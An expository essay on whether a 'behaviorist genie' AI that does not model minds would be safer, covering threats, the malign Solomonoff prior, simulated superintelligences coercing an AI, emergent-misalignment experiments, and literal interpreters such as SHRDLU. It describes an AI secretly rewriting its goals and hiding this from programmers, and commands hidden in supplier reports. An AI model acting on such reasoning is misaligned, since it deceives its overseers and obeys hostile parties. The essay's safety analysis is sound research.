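Experiments have demonstrated the danger from learned characters. The case for the other dangers is so far theoretical.

### Threats

Suppose a criminal threatens to cut the power to a city's trains unless the transit AI hands over its passenger records. Making the threat costs c. The criminal gains G if the AI gives in, and has to spend k on carrying out the threat if it refuses. If p is the chance that the AI gives in, the criminal's expected profit is

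pG − c − (1 − p)k.

With invented values of G = 100, c = 5 and k = 20, the threat is worth making only if p is above 25/120, or about 21%. An AI that can't predict how the criminal will respond to a refusal has no reason to give in, so threatening it makes no sense for a criminal who knows this.

This protection has gaps. A criminal might wrongly believe that the AI understands threats, then make one and carry it out. Criminals might also threaten the AI's operators instead. Repeated punishment could also work on an AI with only behavior rules. If the power fails whenever the AI withholds records and returns whenever it releases some, the AI could learn to release them without representing a criminal. An AI that understood threats but never gave in to them would be as unprofitable to threaten as one that couldn't understand them, but its builders would have to make it refuse reliably and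 convince criminals that it would.

A threat also has to target something the AI cares about. *Thoughts on Human Models* therefore treats threats against an AI with accurately encoded human values as a security problem rather than a flaw in those values. An AI that cares about everyone in the city has a reason to respond to a threat against any resident, but an AI whose only goal is to make a strong alloy does not. Here a genie's limited task protects it more than its ignorance of minds does, because an AI can know what people value without caring about it.

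Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes a threat that exists only in an AI's own reasoning. The AI imagines a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It concludes that this superintelligence would do something terrible unless the AI immediately rewrote its own goals to favor paperclips and hid the change from its programmers. An AI that never models such a being can't be threatened this way, so a ban on modeling minds should work better here than against the criminal, who can also punish the AI or threaten its operators.

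### Worlds whose inhabitants choose the data

An AI has to explain its observations, and some explanations involve other minds. In 2016, Christiano argued that a predictor that favors simple explanations would give weight to some in which intelligent beings are trying to influence it. His argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have printed the data so far. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it. The total weight of a string of data x is

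M(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ,

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. After the data 0101, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(01010) / (M(01010) + M(01011)). The method ignores how long a program takes to run.

People might use such a predictor for important decisions. For example, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a hypothetical case in which people ask it what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They could then read the conclusions without waiting the year.

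Mark Xu restated Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A very short program can generate a whole universe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, takes as little as 6 bytes of code in some programming languages. Xu guessed that a universe with intelligent life would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes, including a rule for which cells to print as output.
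2. If such a universe runs for long enough, beings with goals may evolve in it and spread.
3. These beings discover that their physics is simple. They realize that programs that generate their universe will carry weight in any simplicity-based prediction, including predictions that people in other universes make.
4. They simulate other universes to find people who use such predictors for important decisions. Then they arrange the parts of their own universe that a program would most easily print, so that the output matches what those people's sensors record.
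5. At a crucial moment they change the output. The predictor gives weight to the false continuation, and the people relying on it may make the decision that the simulators want.

Nothing travels between the universes. The simulators have influence only because the predictor includes their universe among its hypotheses.

An honest hypothesis about a camera on Earth has to describe the laws of physics and then single out that camera from everything else in the universe. The simulators' program has to single out the same data, but it may need fewer bits to do so, because the simulators ignore data that no important decision depends on. Xu guessed that ignoring this data, and also focusing on predictors whose programming language happens to suit the simulators' universe, would multiply the program's weight by between a billion and a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening it by 30 to 40 bits.

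A few bits can decide the outcome. Suppose only one honest program and one simulators' program fit the data:

| Length of the simulators' program | Probability that the simulators control the data |
|---|---|
| 20 bits longer than the honest one | 0.0001% |
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% |
| The same | 50% |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% |

More data would not change these probabilities before the crucial moment, since until then both programs predict the same observations.

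### Simulated programmers

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* applies a similar idea to an AI's goals. Suppose the transit AI is meant to do what the people typing its orders really want. A distant superintelligence could simulate a million copies of the AI, each receiving the same keystrokes. If the AI can't tell whether it is a copy, it might put its chance of being the original at one in 1,000,001. It would then conclude that the superintelligence is almost certainly producing the keystrokes, and might try to do what the superintelligence wants.

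According to Arbital, this should work by default if three conditions hold. The AI must reason about what causes its sensory data. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to use logical decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as also determining what accurate models of that agent choose. Finally, its goals must depend on its beliefs about its environment in a way that others can exploit. The superintelligence might not need to run the simulations if it could make the AI expect them.

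A behaviorist genie would not meet the second condition, and Arbital gives this as one of the reasons to build one. The genie loses little by not thinking about distant superintelligences, because no known task for a genie requires it. Arbital also suggests alarms that sound if an AI starts imagining distant superintelligences, and goals that depend partly on a direct signal, such as a switch that the programmers can press whatever the AI believes about them.

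Christiano thought it was futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering a scenario that people can imagine. He was much more optimistic about straightforward ways to prevent the harm, and he saw the subject as a distraction from more pressing problems.

A ban on modeling minds would also have to cover more than explicit models of agents. In Christiano's argument, the predictor searches through programs that simulate universes, and nothing in a universe's code labels part of it as a mind. The genie's builders would therefore have to limit the whole class of models it searches, as they would to prevent it from simulating people.

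### How far the argument reaches

One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then turns hostile must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu replied that the program only has to describe a simple universe, whose inhabitants work out the hostile strategy themselves.

Critics also doubt that the inhabitants could tell which part of their universe the program prints. Christiano answered that a camera on Earth is an obscure place to read data from too, so the honest program faces the same difficulty. Simulators can also write to many places at once. Simulators with different goals might cancel one another out, but a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that the simplest universe might dominate, or the simulators might agree to share their influence.

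The practical objection is stronger. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that nobody can compute the method exactly, and that its predictions depend on the choice of programming language. Real predictors must limit running time, which counts heavily against a program that generates a universe, waits for life to evolve and then simulates other universes. The simulators can't compute the method exactly either, so they would have to guess how it behaves or target practical predictors that give their slow universe little weight.

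*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former skeptic, partly defends the argument. Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it assigns too low a probability to its own situation, which could make simulators seem more plausible. But the argument also requires the simulators' universe to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants to care a great deal about other universes. The post's guess is that Solomonoff induction "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

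An AI might also learn from experience that nobody is interfering. Suppose it starts out 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and expects the simulators to interfere at half of all important moments. Each important moment without interference halves the odds that it is in a simulation, so after 17 of them its confidence falls below 50%. A commenter on Arbital therefore called persistent belief in a simulation a failure of learning. Another participant replied that the belief might not be an error, since a superintelligence would need so few resources to simulate an early AI that it could do so millions of times. In a reply quoted in the former skeptic's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai added that simulators could stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from the undisturbed history, so that many simulations would always match the AI's past.

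*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends the worry to predictors that developers train. It warns that if training produces a very general search over explanations, that search will include the hypothesis that the predictor is in a simulation. This limits how unlikely an event people can safely ask the predictor to assume. Suppose a predictor puts the chance that it is in a simulation at one in 10,000, and people ask it to assume an event that has a one-in-a-million chance in the ordinary world. If one simulator in ten would stage that event, the predictor will put the chance that it is in a simulation at about 91%, and its answer will mostly describe what simulators would do next. No experiment described in these debates has found a trained system reasoning this way.

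### Agents inside a prediction

An AI could also create a hostile reasoner while trying to predict one. To predict what a strong Go program will play, for example, an AI generally has to find strong moves itself. Kumar and Garrabrant argue more generally that predicting a goal-directed reasoner can turn into a search through possibilities that include goal-directed reasoners. They think that designing an AI to predict human preferences makes such unexpected agents only slightly more likely.

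A Go player simulated inside an AI is harmless because its goals concern only the board. But if a simulated agent wanted to affect the outside world and worked out that it was inside a prediction, it might try to use its predicted behavior to influence the AI. Suppose the transit AI simulates a rival planner to copy the planner's best ideas. The simulated planner could produce an excellent timetable with a hidden flaw, and the AI might adopt it.

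This is a particular problem for a genie, which might have a great deal of computing power but use only a fraction of it because its goals are limited. A participant in the Arbital discussion described the worry that the genie could come to contain something smaller than itself, with hostile goals and no such limits. Another participant was unconvinced, arguing that an AI with so much computing power would probably also reason about how to think safely, and that its builders would need it to judge its own robustness correctly anyway.

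The danger arises when the AI predicts a planner's behavior by using the planner's preferences to search for the planner's best plan. The AI can apply a rule such as "This planner adds ten minutes to every connection," or record that the planner prefers short routes, without running such a search. Banning that kind of search would remove this source of unexpected agents, although training might still produce agents for other reasons.

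### Characters learned from text

The experimental evidence comes from language models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under various other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models trained to reason step by step. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments that produced the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families using narrow datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations.

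OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the effect in terms of personas, the types of people whose writing a language model learns to imitate. Further training that rewards what a malicious person would write may strengthen that whole persona, not just the rewarded habit.

A simplified calculation shows how a few examples could do this. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the writer of its answers is helpful and a 1% probability that the writer is malicious. A helpful writer produces insecure code 5% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, so each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After two examples the probability of malice is about 50%, and after five it is 99.9%. Training adjusts a network's numbers and does not literally perform this calculation. A careless writer could also produce insecure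 code, so the examples don't fit only a malicious one.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside a model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features, each active for a narrow range of text. The feature that most effectively pushed the original model toward misalignment responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that try to change the character a chatbot is playing. In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature because it seemed to represent a character with consistent traits rather than just one trait.

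*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates the origin of such features in four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. The researchers then steered the models by adding features to their network activity as they ran. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering also returned misaligned models nearly to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

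Changing the features changed the answers, which is good evidence that the features affect behavior. The evidence about their origin is weaker, because finding villains in the matching documents does not prove that a model trained without those documents would be immune.

A harmful character is also not the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active, and that reactivating several of them improves a misaligned model's behavior. Many of the features that worked best for this had little power to make the original model misaligned when researchers suppressed them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested whether making a model more honest would undo the damage. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, then steered it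 toward honesty by two methods:

| Measure | Original model | After risky training | Steered toward honesty (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% and 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 and 60.6 |
| Honesty score | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% and 74.6% |

The steered model was more honest than the original but still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, so dishonesty accounts for only part of the change.

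The effect also varies by question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the harmful training helped predict how badly it would later answer particular questions. Some of the vulnerability therefore seems to be present before that training begins.

Someone who controls a small part of a model's training data can change its behavior far outside the subject of that data, without anyone having to simulate a hostile mind. A developer could do the same by accident. Wang and colleagues restored good behavior with a few hundred harmless examples, so the damage can be reversible, but developers have to notice it first.

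An AI that learned only physics and engineering would have no villains to imitate. Training it on faulty designs might only make it produce faulty designs, though these experiments did not test such a system. A genie built from a language model would lack this protection unless its developers could remove the characters it had already learned.

### What a system blind to minds would miss

The opposite worry is that an AI can't recognize a liar if it can't model minds. Suppose a supplier tests train brakes and gets paid only if they pass. One batch in ten is faulty, and the supplier reports a pass for every good batch and for 60% of the faulty ones. An AI that understands the supplier's incentive could estimate these figures and conclude that a batch reported as passing has a 6.3% chance of being faulty. An AI that assumes every report is 99% accurate would put the chance at 0.1%.

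After enough brake failures, a behaviorist genie could learn the rule that reports from suppliers who get paid for a pass are often wrong. But an AI that models minds might see the problem before the first delivery. A genie is therefore most vulnerable to new kinds of deception, especially when a single success does serious harm.

The genie's builders could compensate with checks that don't depend on judging motives. The genie could test some of the brakes itself, or require a second report from an inspector whose pay doesn't depend on the result. It could accept orders only through one secure channel and treat all other text as data, so that it wouldn't obey a command hidden in a supplier's report. These checks would also help an AI that models people, since a skilled liar might fool it.

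They would not stop an authorized operator who wants to misuse the genie. If an employee orders a change to railway signals that will cause a crash, a genie with a good model of railways might predict the crash and refuse. But if the employee orders an alloy for a weapon and describes it only by its strength and melting point, the genie could not tell from the order what the alloy is for. Other people would have to review such orders.

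A separate program could also model people and warn the operators about suspicious messages. That program would be open to some of the same attacks, but an attacker would gain less by influencing it if it could only raise an alarm. The attacker might still manipulate it into not raising one, so the genie's other checks would have to work without it.

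## Programs that take instructions literally

A genie that accepts orders through one secure channel still has to turn each order into something it can carry out. A literal interpreter does this by using the meanings of the words to translate each sentence into a formal command, without reasoning about the speaker. Programmers have built systems close to this since around 1970, and some followed quite complicated instructions.

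### One command in the blocks world

Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described SHRDLU, a program that controlled a simulated one-handed robot. The simulation, shown on a screen, contained only a table, a box, and some colored blocks and pyramids. People typed commands and questions in ordinary English, and SHRDLU took 5 to 20 seconds to process each one.

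In one sample dialogue, the robot was holding a red block when the user told it to find "a block which is taller than the one you are holding" and "put it into the box". SHRDLU handled the order roughly as follows:

1. Its grammar divided the sentence into clauses and noun groups and labeled each with features, such as "imperative" for an order. It treated the two clauses joined by "and" as separate commands.
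2. It took "one" to stand for "block", the most recent suitable noun. The word "the" implied a particular block, so SHRDLU looked in its database for the block in the robot's hand and put that block's internal name in place of the phrase.
3. It turned the rest of the description into a test that any object could pass or fail: x is a block, and height(x) > height(red block).
4. It worked out what "it" meant.
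5. It made "the chosen block is in the box" a goal and called the procedure for achieving goals of that kind.

The fourth step was difficult because "it" could have meant either the taller block or the one in the robot's hand. SHRDLU gave each candidate a plausibility score that depended mainly on grammar. The subject of a clause scored higher than its object, and both scored higher than a noun group inside a subordinate clause. SHRDLU chose the taller block and printed a message stating this assumption. If the scores had been too close, it would have displayed both readings and prompted the user to pick one.

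The procedure in the fifth step broke the goal into smaller goals. To put the taller block in the box, SHRDLU had to find a space there and grasp the block. To grasp the block, it had to clear anything off the top and empty the robot's hand, which meant finding a space on the table for the red block. Every plan was built from three basic actions: moving the hand, grasping and letting go. SHRDLU planned the whole sequence before the robot moved, and if a step was impossible, it went back and tried another way.

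Some orders left SHRDLU a choice. If told to pick up "a red ball", it could look for one that was near the hand and had nothing resting on it. If no red ball met all its preferences, SHRDLU gradually relaxed them, but it never relaxed the user's requirements. The preferences were meant to save the robot work, so SHRDLU didn't need to predict which ball the user would like best.

### Phrases with more than one meaning

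When a user typed "grasp the pyramid", SHRDLU found three pyramids, replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant, and did nothing. Two questions later the user mentioned "the pyramid" again, and SHRDLU took this to mean the blue pyramid it had just named in an answer, because its rule was to prefer the most recently mentioned object.

To apply this rule, SHRDLU marked each fact in its database with the number of the last sentence that had used it. If too many objects matched a phrase, it searched again using only facts from the current and previous sentences, then extended the search back one sentence at a time. It stopped when it had the right number of objects. If the number jumped from too few to too many, it stopped and reported the problem.

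SHRDLU resolved other ambiguities by checking the scene. An order to put "the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid already on a block or to a block already in the box. SHRDLU found that only the second reading fit the scene and moved the pyramid onto the block.

Sometimes neither the conversation nor the scene settled what a phrase meant. A user asked how many things were "on top of green cubes", which could mean directly on the surface or anywhere above. SHRDLU worked out the answer under each reading. The answers differed and neither reading was clearly more plausible, so it asked which one the user meant. Winograd wrote that a hearer has no way "to read minds", so the obvious alternative is to ask the speaker to explain.

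### What SHRDLU represented about its user

SHRDLU's database had an entry for the user, named "FRIEND", but it recorded very little about this person, mainly what they liked. When the user typed that they liked blocks that were not red but didn't like anything that supported a pyramid, SHRDLU created two rules. It could then work out whether the user liked the box, which had a pyramid in it. It also treated "the blue pyramid is nice" as a fact about the user's tastes, because Winograd thought calling something nice reveals more about the speaker than about the object.

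SHRDLU's record of the user's preferences was a human model in the broad sense, but it contained only what the user had stated and what followed logically from those statements. SHRDLU used it to answer questions about the user's tastes and could not guess at tastes the user hadn't mentioned.

Winograd also gave SHRDLU a few assumptions about speakers in general. One was that people rarely ask a question that has just been answered. If the previous exchange already answered one reading of a question, SHRDLU took 500 points off that reading's plausibility. In one case, SHRDLU had just mentioned "the green pyramid" and the user asked "what color is it?" The pyramid's color had already been given, so SHRDLU took "it" to mean another object.

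These assumptions resemble the behavior rules a behaviorist genie might be allowed to use, because SHRDLU could apply them without representing what the speaker knew.

### Moon rocks and state borders

LUNAR, another early program, answered questions about real data, the chemical analyses of the 58 pounds of moon rock that the Apollo 11 astronauts had brought back. Johnson (1985), in *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, explains that to use this database, a geologist "would have to think like a computer". LUNAR let geologists type their questions in English instead. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *April 4, 1973* gives the example of a request for the average concentration of aluminum in high alkali rocks. A program can answer that without knowing why anyone wants the figure, as long as its programmers have already defined "high alkali".

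William Woods, who led the work on LUNAR, had earlier built a program that answered questions about airline schedules. His *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (1977) discusses both programs, along with a later one for planning trips. According to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, geologists at a 1971 conference asked LUNAR 111 questions, and it interpreted 78% of them correctly. It had much more trouble with questions from non-geologists. LUNAR did not need to represent geologists' minds, but it depended on users asking questions the way geologists do.

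Programmers had to write the language rules for SHRDLU and LUNAR by hand. In the 1990s researchers began to train programs to do semantic parsing, which means translating sentences into formal expressions that a computer can execute. John Zelle and Raymond Mooney published an influential example in 1996, a program that learned from questions about United States geography, each paired with the correct formal query. It answered new questions more accurately than a hand-written program for the same database. The collection of questions became a standard test called GeoQuery.

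In 2005, Luke Zettlemoyer and Michael Collins trained a program that learned both the meanings of words and how to combine them. It could translate "What states border Texas?" into

λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas),

which stands for every x such that x is a state and x borders Texas. The noun "states" supplies the first condition, "border" supplies the relation in the second, and "Texas" fills one of its places. Nothing in the formula refers to the person asking.

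The program answered about 79% of new GeoQuery questions correctly. When it produced a formula, it was right about 96% of the time, so in most of its failures it produced no formula rather than a wrong one. That would be useful in a genie, because a user can reword a rejected order but may not notice when the genie has misunderstood one.

Researchers also applied these methods to movement. In 2011, David Chen and Mooney trained a program on records of people following written directions through virtual corridors, without giving it the correct formal commands. It followed a little over half of single-sentence instructions correctly but only about one in six complete routes, since one wrong turn can ruin the whole route. That year, Stefanie Tellex and colleagues had a simulated forklift follow orders such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck" by matching each phrase to an object, a place or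 an action.

Tellex and colleagues later studied the reverse problem. A robot assembling furniture sometimes got stuck and had to ask a person to help, for example by handing it a part. To choose its words, the robot predicted how a listener would interpret each possible request. A genie's safety depends partly on asking its user questions, and it may need a model of how people interpret sentences to make those questions clear, even if it can follow orders without one. SHRDLU composed its questions without such a model by filling in fixed templates with phrases from the user's sentence and from its dictionary.

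### A language taught from scratch

In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) tested how quickly a program could learn from a person when it started with no language. In their game, SHRDLURN, the player sees stacks of colored blocks and a goal arrangement. The program can move the blocks but can't see the goal. The player types an instruction in any language, and the program displays a ranked list of arrangements it could produce. The player scrolls to the one they meant and selects it, which moves the blocks and gives the program an example to learn from.

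Behind each arrangement is a formal command. For example,

remove(leftmost(with(red)))

takes the top block off the leftmost stack that has a red block on top. The program scores each possible command z for an instruction x using the formula

p(z | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, z)),

where φ(x, z) lists which words and short phrases in the instruction occur together with which parts of the command, and θ holds a learned weight for each pairing. All the weights start at zero. Each time the player selects an arrangement, the program adjusts the weights to make that result more probable. If the player types "remove red" and selects the matching result, the pairings of "remove" with the removal command and "red" with the color both gain weight.

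Wang and colleagues paid 100 people three dollars each to complete 50 tasks, without showing them any sample instructions. The players typed 10,223 instructions. Most used English, but one used Polish and five made up their own languages. Another 22 typed things like single letters or "how are you" and never taught the program a real language. They finished mostly by scrolling, past an average of 21.6 results per instruction, compared with 7.4 for everyone else.

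The program could do without much knowledge of people partly because many players adapted to it, learning which instructions it could handle. One began with "Remove the red ones" and ended with "Remove red". Another stopped alternating between "remove" and "discard". The most successful players tended to use short, consistent instructions structured like the program's formal commands. Players who described the finished arrangement, or who used row and column numbers, did badly.

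### What a model of the speaker added

Without a model of the speaker, the program often responded to "remove cyan" by removing red if it had already learned "remove red", because it recognized "remove" and had connected that word with red. A child usually wouldn't make this mistake, because children tend to assume that a new word refers to something they don't yet have a name for.

Wang and colleagues added this kind of reasoning in two steps. The program first estimates how likely a cooperative speaker would be to choose each instruction for a given command, then works backward from the instruction to the command. In their example, the program has learned only "remove red" and has to interpret "remove cyan":

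| Possible meaning of "remove cyan" | Without a speaker model | Chance that a speaker with this meaning would type "remove cyan" | With a speaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove red | 60% | 43% | 24% |
| Remove cyan | 20% | 67% | 38% |
| Something else | 20% | 67% | 38% |

The last column divides each figure in the third column by that column's total. For removing red, this gives 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.67 + 0.67), or about 24%. A speaker who wanted to remove red would more likely have typed "remove red", so the program assigns a lower probability to that meaning of "cyan", though it still hasn't determined what the word means.

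The researchers measured how often the program's first guess was right, using only what it had learned from the player so far:

| Program | Ten most successful players | All 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizes whole instructions | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| Learns from words and phrases | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Learns from words and phrases, with a speaker model | 52.8% | 33.8% |

The program that memorized whole instructions worked like a small version of Block's lookup table, and it did worst because players often typed instructions it had never seen. Learning from words and phrases instead nearly doubled accuracy. The speaker model raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points for the ten best players but by only half a point overall. It could reduce accuracy for inconsistent players because it assumed they chose their words carefully.

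These results suggest that a literal interpreter does nearly as well as one that models the speaker when the world is small and the user gives feedback after every instruction. Wang and colleagues expected the speaker model to matter less as the program gained experience with each word, though even in SHRDLURN most instructions appeared only once. But the program's first guess is right about half the time, which is good enough only because the player can choose another result from the list. A transit AI that closed the wrong station half the time would be useless unless its user could inspect each closure before it took effect.

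### Language models as translators

The closest modern equivalent of LUNAR is a program that turns questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. BIRD, a 2023 benchmark for comparing such programs, contains questions about 95 databases. Skilled people answer about 93% of the questions correctly, and by late 2025 the best programs were answering more than 80% correctly.

Spider 2.0, which Fangyu Lei and colleagues presented in 2025, contains 632 harder tasks based on real business use. Some of its databases have more than 1,000 columns, and some correct answers need over 100 lines of SQL. A system built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of these tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider benchmark. The model is from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to 2026 systems, but the gap shows how much easier translation is when the database is small and tidy.

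In January 2026, Tengjun Jin and colleagues reported errors in more than half of the problems they checked from the BIRD and Spider 2.0 benchmarks. Some of the queries listed as correct did not answer the question, and some questions were ambiguous. A small difference between two systems' scores may therefore mean little.

All the leading systems on these benchmarks rely on language models, which creates a problem for a behaviorist genie. Suppose engineers build a transit planner that models only tracks and trains, and use a language model to translate orders into formal commands for it. The language model learned from human text and probably represents a good deal about what users believe and want, so the system as a whole would still contain a model of human minds.

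The arrangement may still be safer than a single AI that does everything, because the translator can influence the planner only through commands. Suppose each command names one of 64 stations, one of four actions and one of 32 periods of the day. That allows 64 × 4 × 32 = 8,192 commands, or 2¹³, so a single command can carry at most 13 bits. It would be hard to fit a psychological profile of an engineer into 13 bits, though thousands of commands could carry much more.

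The channel back to the user is wider. If the translator writes its own questions and explanations, it can use everything it knows about people to influence the answers. It might describe a proposed closure in the terms most likely to make the user agree. Its builders could limit this by having a simple program write the questions from fixed templates, as SHRDLU did.

### A narrow translator

The other option is to build the translator without a language model. Engineers would train it only on transit orders paired with formal commands, much as Zettlemoyer and Collins trained theirs on geography questions. Its vocabulary would cover very little besides stations, trains and times. It would reject any order it couldn't translate.

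Its output would have to be something people can check. An order to close Central Station on Sunday might become

close(station = Central, from = Sunday 00:00, to = Sunday 24:00).

A small program could check that the station exists and that the user has the authority to give the command. It could also use fixed templates to turn the command back into plain English, and simulate the result to show the user which trains would no longer stop. The user would then approve or reject the command before it ran. In SHRDLURN, the player's choice from a list serves a similar purpose.

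A narrow translator would make more mistakes than a language model, but users might find those mistakes easier to spot. For example, it might confuse Central Station with Central Avenue, whereas a language model's mistake might be a sensible command that the user didn't quite ask for. Some invented figures show how the two effects could balance:

| | Narrow translator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
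| Orders translated wrongly | 10% | 3% |
| Mistakes that the user catches | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong commands carried out | 2.0% | 2.4% |

With these figures, the less accurate translator leads to fewer wrong commands. If users caught half of the language model's mistakes, only 1.5% of its commands would be wrong, and it would be the better choice. The comparison depends on how often users catch mistakes, which engineers could measure by including deliberate mistakes in a test.

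Users also may not understand a command even when it can be checked. Few passengers or politicians can read 100 lines of SQL, and a query can run without errors while counting the wrong thing. The translator might turn "How many people used the station?" into a query that counts journeys, so that someone who passed through twice counts as two people. The narrow translator works best for commands that can be explained in a sentence.

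### Closed worlds

SHRDLU and LUNAR needed little or no model of humans because their programmers had settled in advance much of what a listener usually has to work out about a speaker. They did this partly by limiting each program to a closed world. SHRDLU's database held the size, shape, color and position of every object, so a search for "the pyramid" would find every pyramid there was. When a user wrongly said that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, SHRDLU corrected the number to four. An order could not damage anything outside the scene because nothing else existed, so SHRDLU needed no way to predict whether the user would object to a side effect.

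SHRDLU's vocabulary was also fixed unless a user extended it, so it never had to guess what a person might mean by an unfamiliar word. When one user typed "steeple", SHRDLU stopped and reported that it didn't know the word. The user defined a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, then told SHRDLU to build one, and it did.

Finally, each order came with an explicit test of success. The database showed whether a block was in the box, for example. When told to stack up two pyramids, SHRDLU tried, failed and reported that it couldn't. It didn't need to predict a person's opinion of the result because the test didn't depend on one.

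Ordinary language quickly breaks these conditions. Winograd gave the example of city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the reason is that "they advocated revolution", it means the women. Since the grammar is the same in both cases, a program has to know what councilmen and demonstrators are likely to want, which a description of blocks would not include. SHRDLU's rules for "it" and "they" relied mostly on grammar and recent mentions, and Winograd did not attempt a general way to judge which reading was more reasonable.

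Adding words and facts can extend a closed world, but people's reasons and unstated wishes are much harder to list than blocks. A literal interpreter also can't recover the parts of an order that the speaker left out. It could carry out an order to close platform 2 until a sensor shows that the new rails are in place, because the platform is in the database, "close" has a definition, and the sensor reading marks the end of the job. An order to make platform 2 less unpleasant has no such test, so the translator would have to send it back. The city's staff would then have to decide what they found unpleasant and order specific changes, such as more seats or a quieter ventilation fan.

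## What a literal reading of an instruction leaves out

Suppose the staff order the genie to replace the fan on platform 2 with a quieter one. Read literally, even this specific order leaves three things open. If the platform has two fans, the genie has to work out which one the staff meant. The order also omits conditions the staff would insist on, for instance that the new fan should move as much air as the old one. And if the noise comes from a loose grille, a new fan won't give the staff the more pleasant platform they wanted. Filling these gaps takes different amounts of knowledge about people.

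### Which meaning the speaker intended

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and use that assumption to work out what the speaker means. In 1975 he described "maxims of conversation" that cooperative speakers follow, such as being truthful, giving enough information and not being long-winded. A listener who expects speakers to follow these maxims can consider why a speaker chose one word and not another.

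Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this idea into a calculation, now known as the rational speech act model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its basic version as three equations. In the first, a literal listener hears an utterance u and rules out every situation s in which it is false:

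L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here P(s) is how likely the situation seemed beforehand, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. Next, a speaker tends to choose words that would lead this literal listener to the right answer with little effort:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of saying u, and α, the speaker's "rationality", measures how reliably the speaker picks the best words. Finally, a listener who models the speaker works backward from the words to the situation:

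L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Suppose a speaker wants to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and can use only one word. The objects are equally likely to come up, α is 1, and the words cost nothing. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a 50% chance. The second equation gives the chance that the speaker would use each word:

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
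|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", which fits nothing else. Hearing "blue" therefore favors the square. The listener who models the speaker gives it a probability of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%,

which leaves 40% for the blue circle.

A listener's prior expectations can outweigh this reasoning. If the circle is three times as likely to come up as the blue square, a literal listener who hears "blue" gives the circle a 75% chance. A listener who models the speaker lowers that to 67% but still picks the circle.

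Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking 263 people to bet on which object a speaker meant. They separately measured expectations about which object the speaker would mean, by telling other people that the speaker had used a word those people didn't know. The expectations alone barely predicted the bets (a correlation of 0.19), but combining them with the speaker model predicted the average bets almost perfectly (0.99). The correlation was still 0.87 without the easy cases, in which the model gave an object a 0% or 100% chance.

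### Whether a genie could use this speaker model

A behaviorist genie's approved model class could probably include a speaker model this simple. In their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), Frank and Goodman show that, with α set to 1 and equal word costs, the second equation reduces to

P(w | r) ∝ 1 / |w|,

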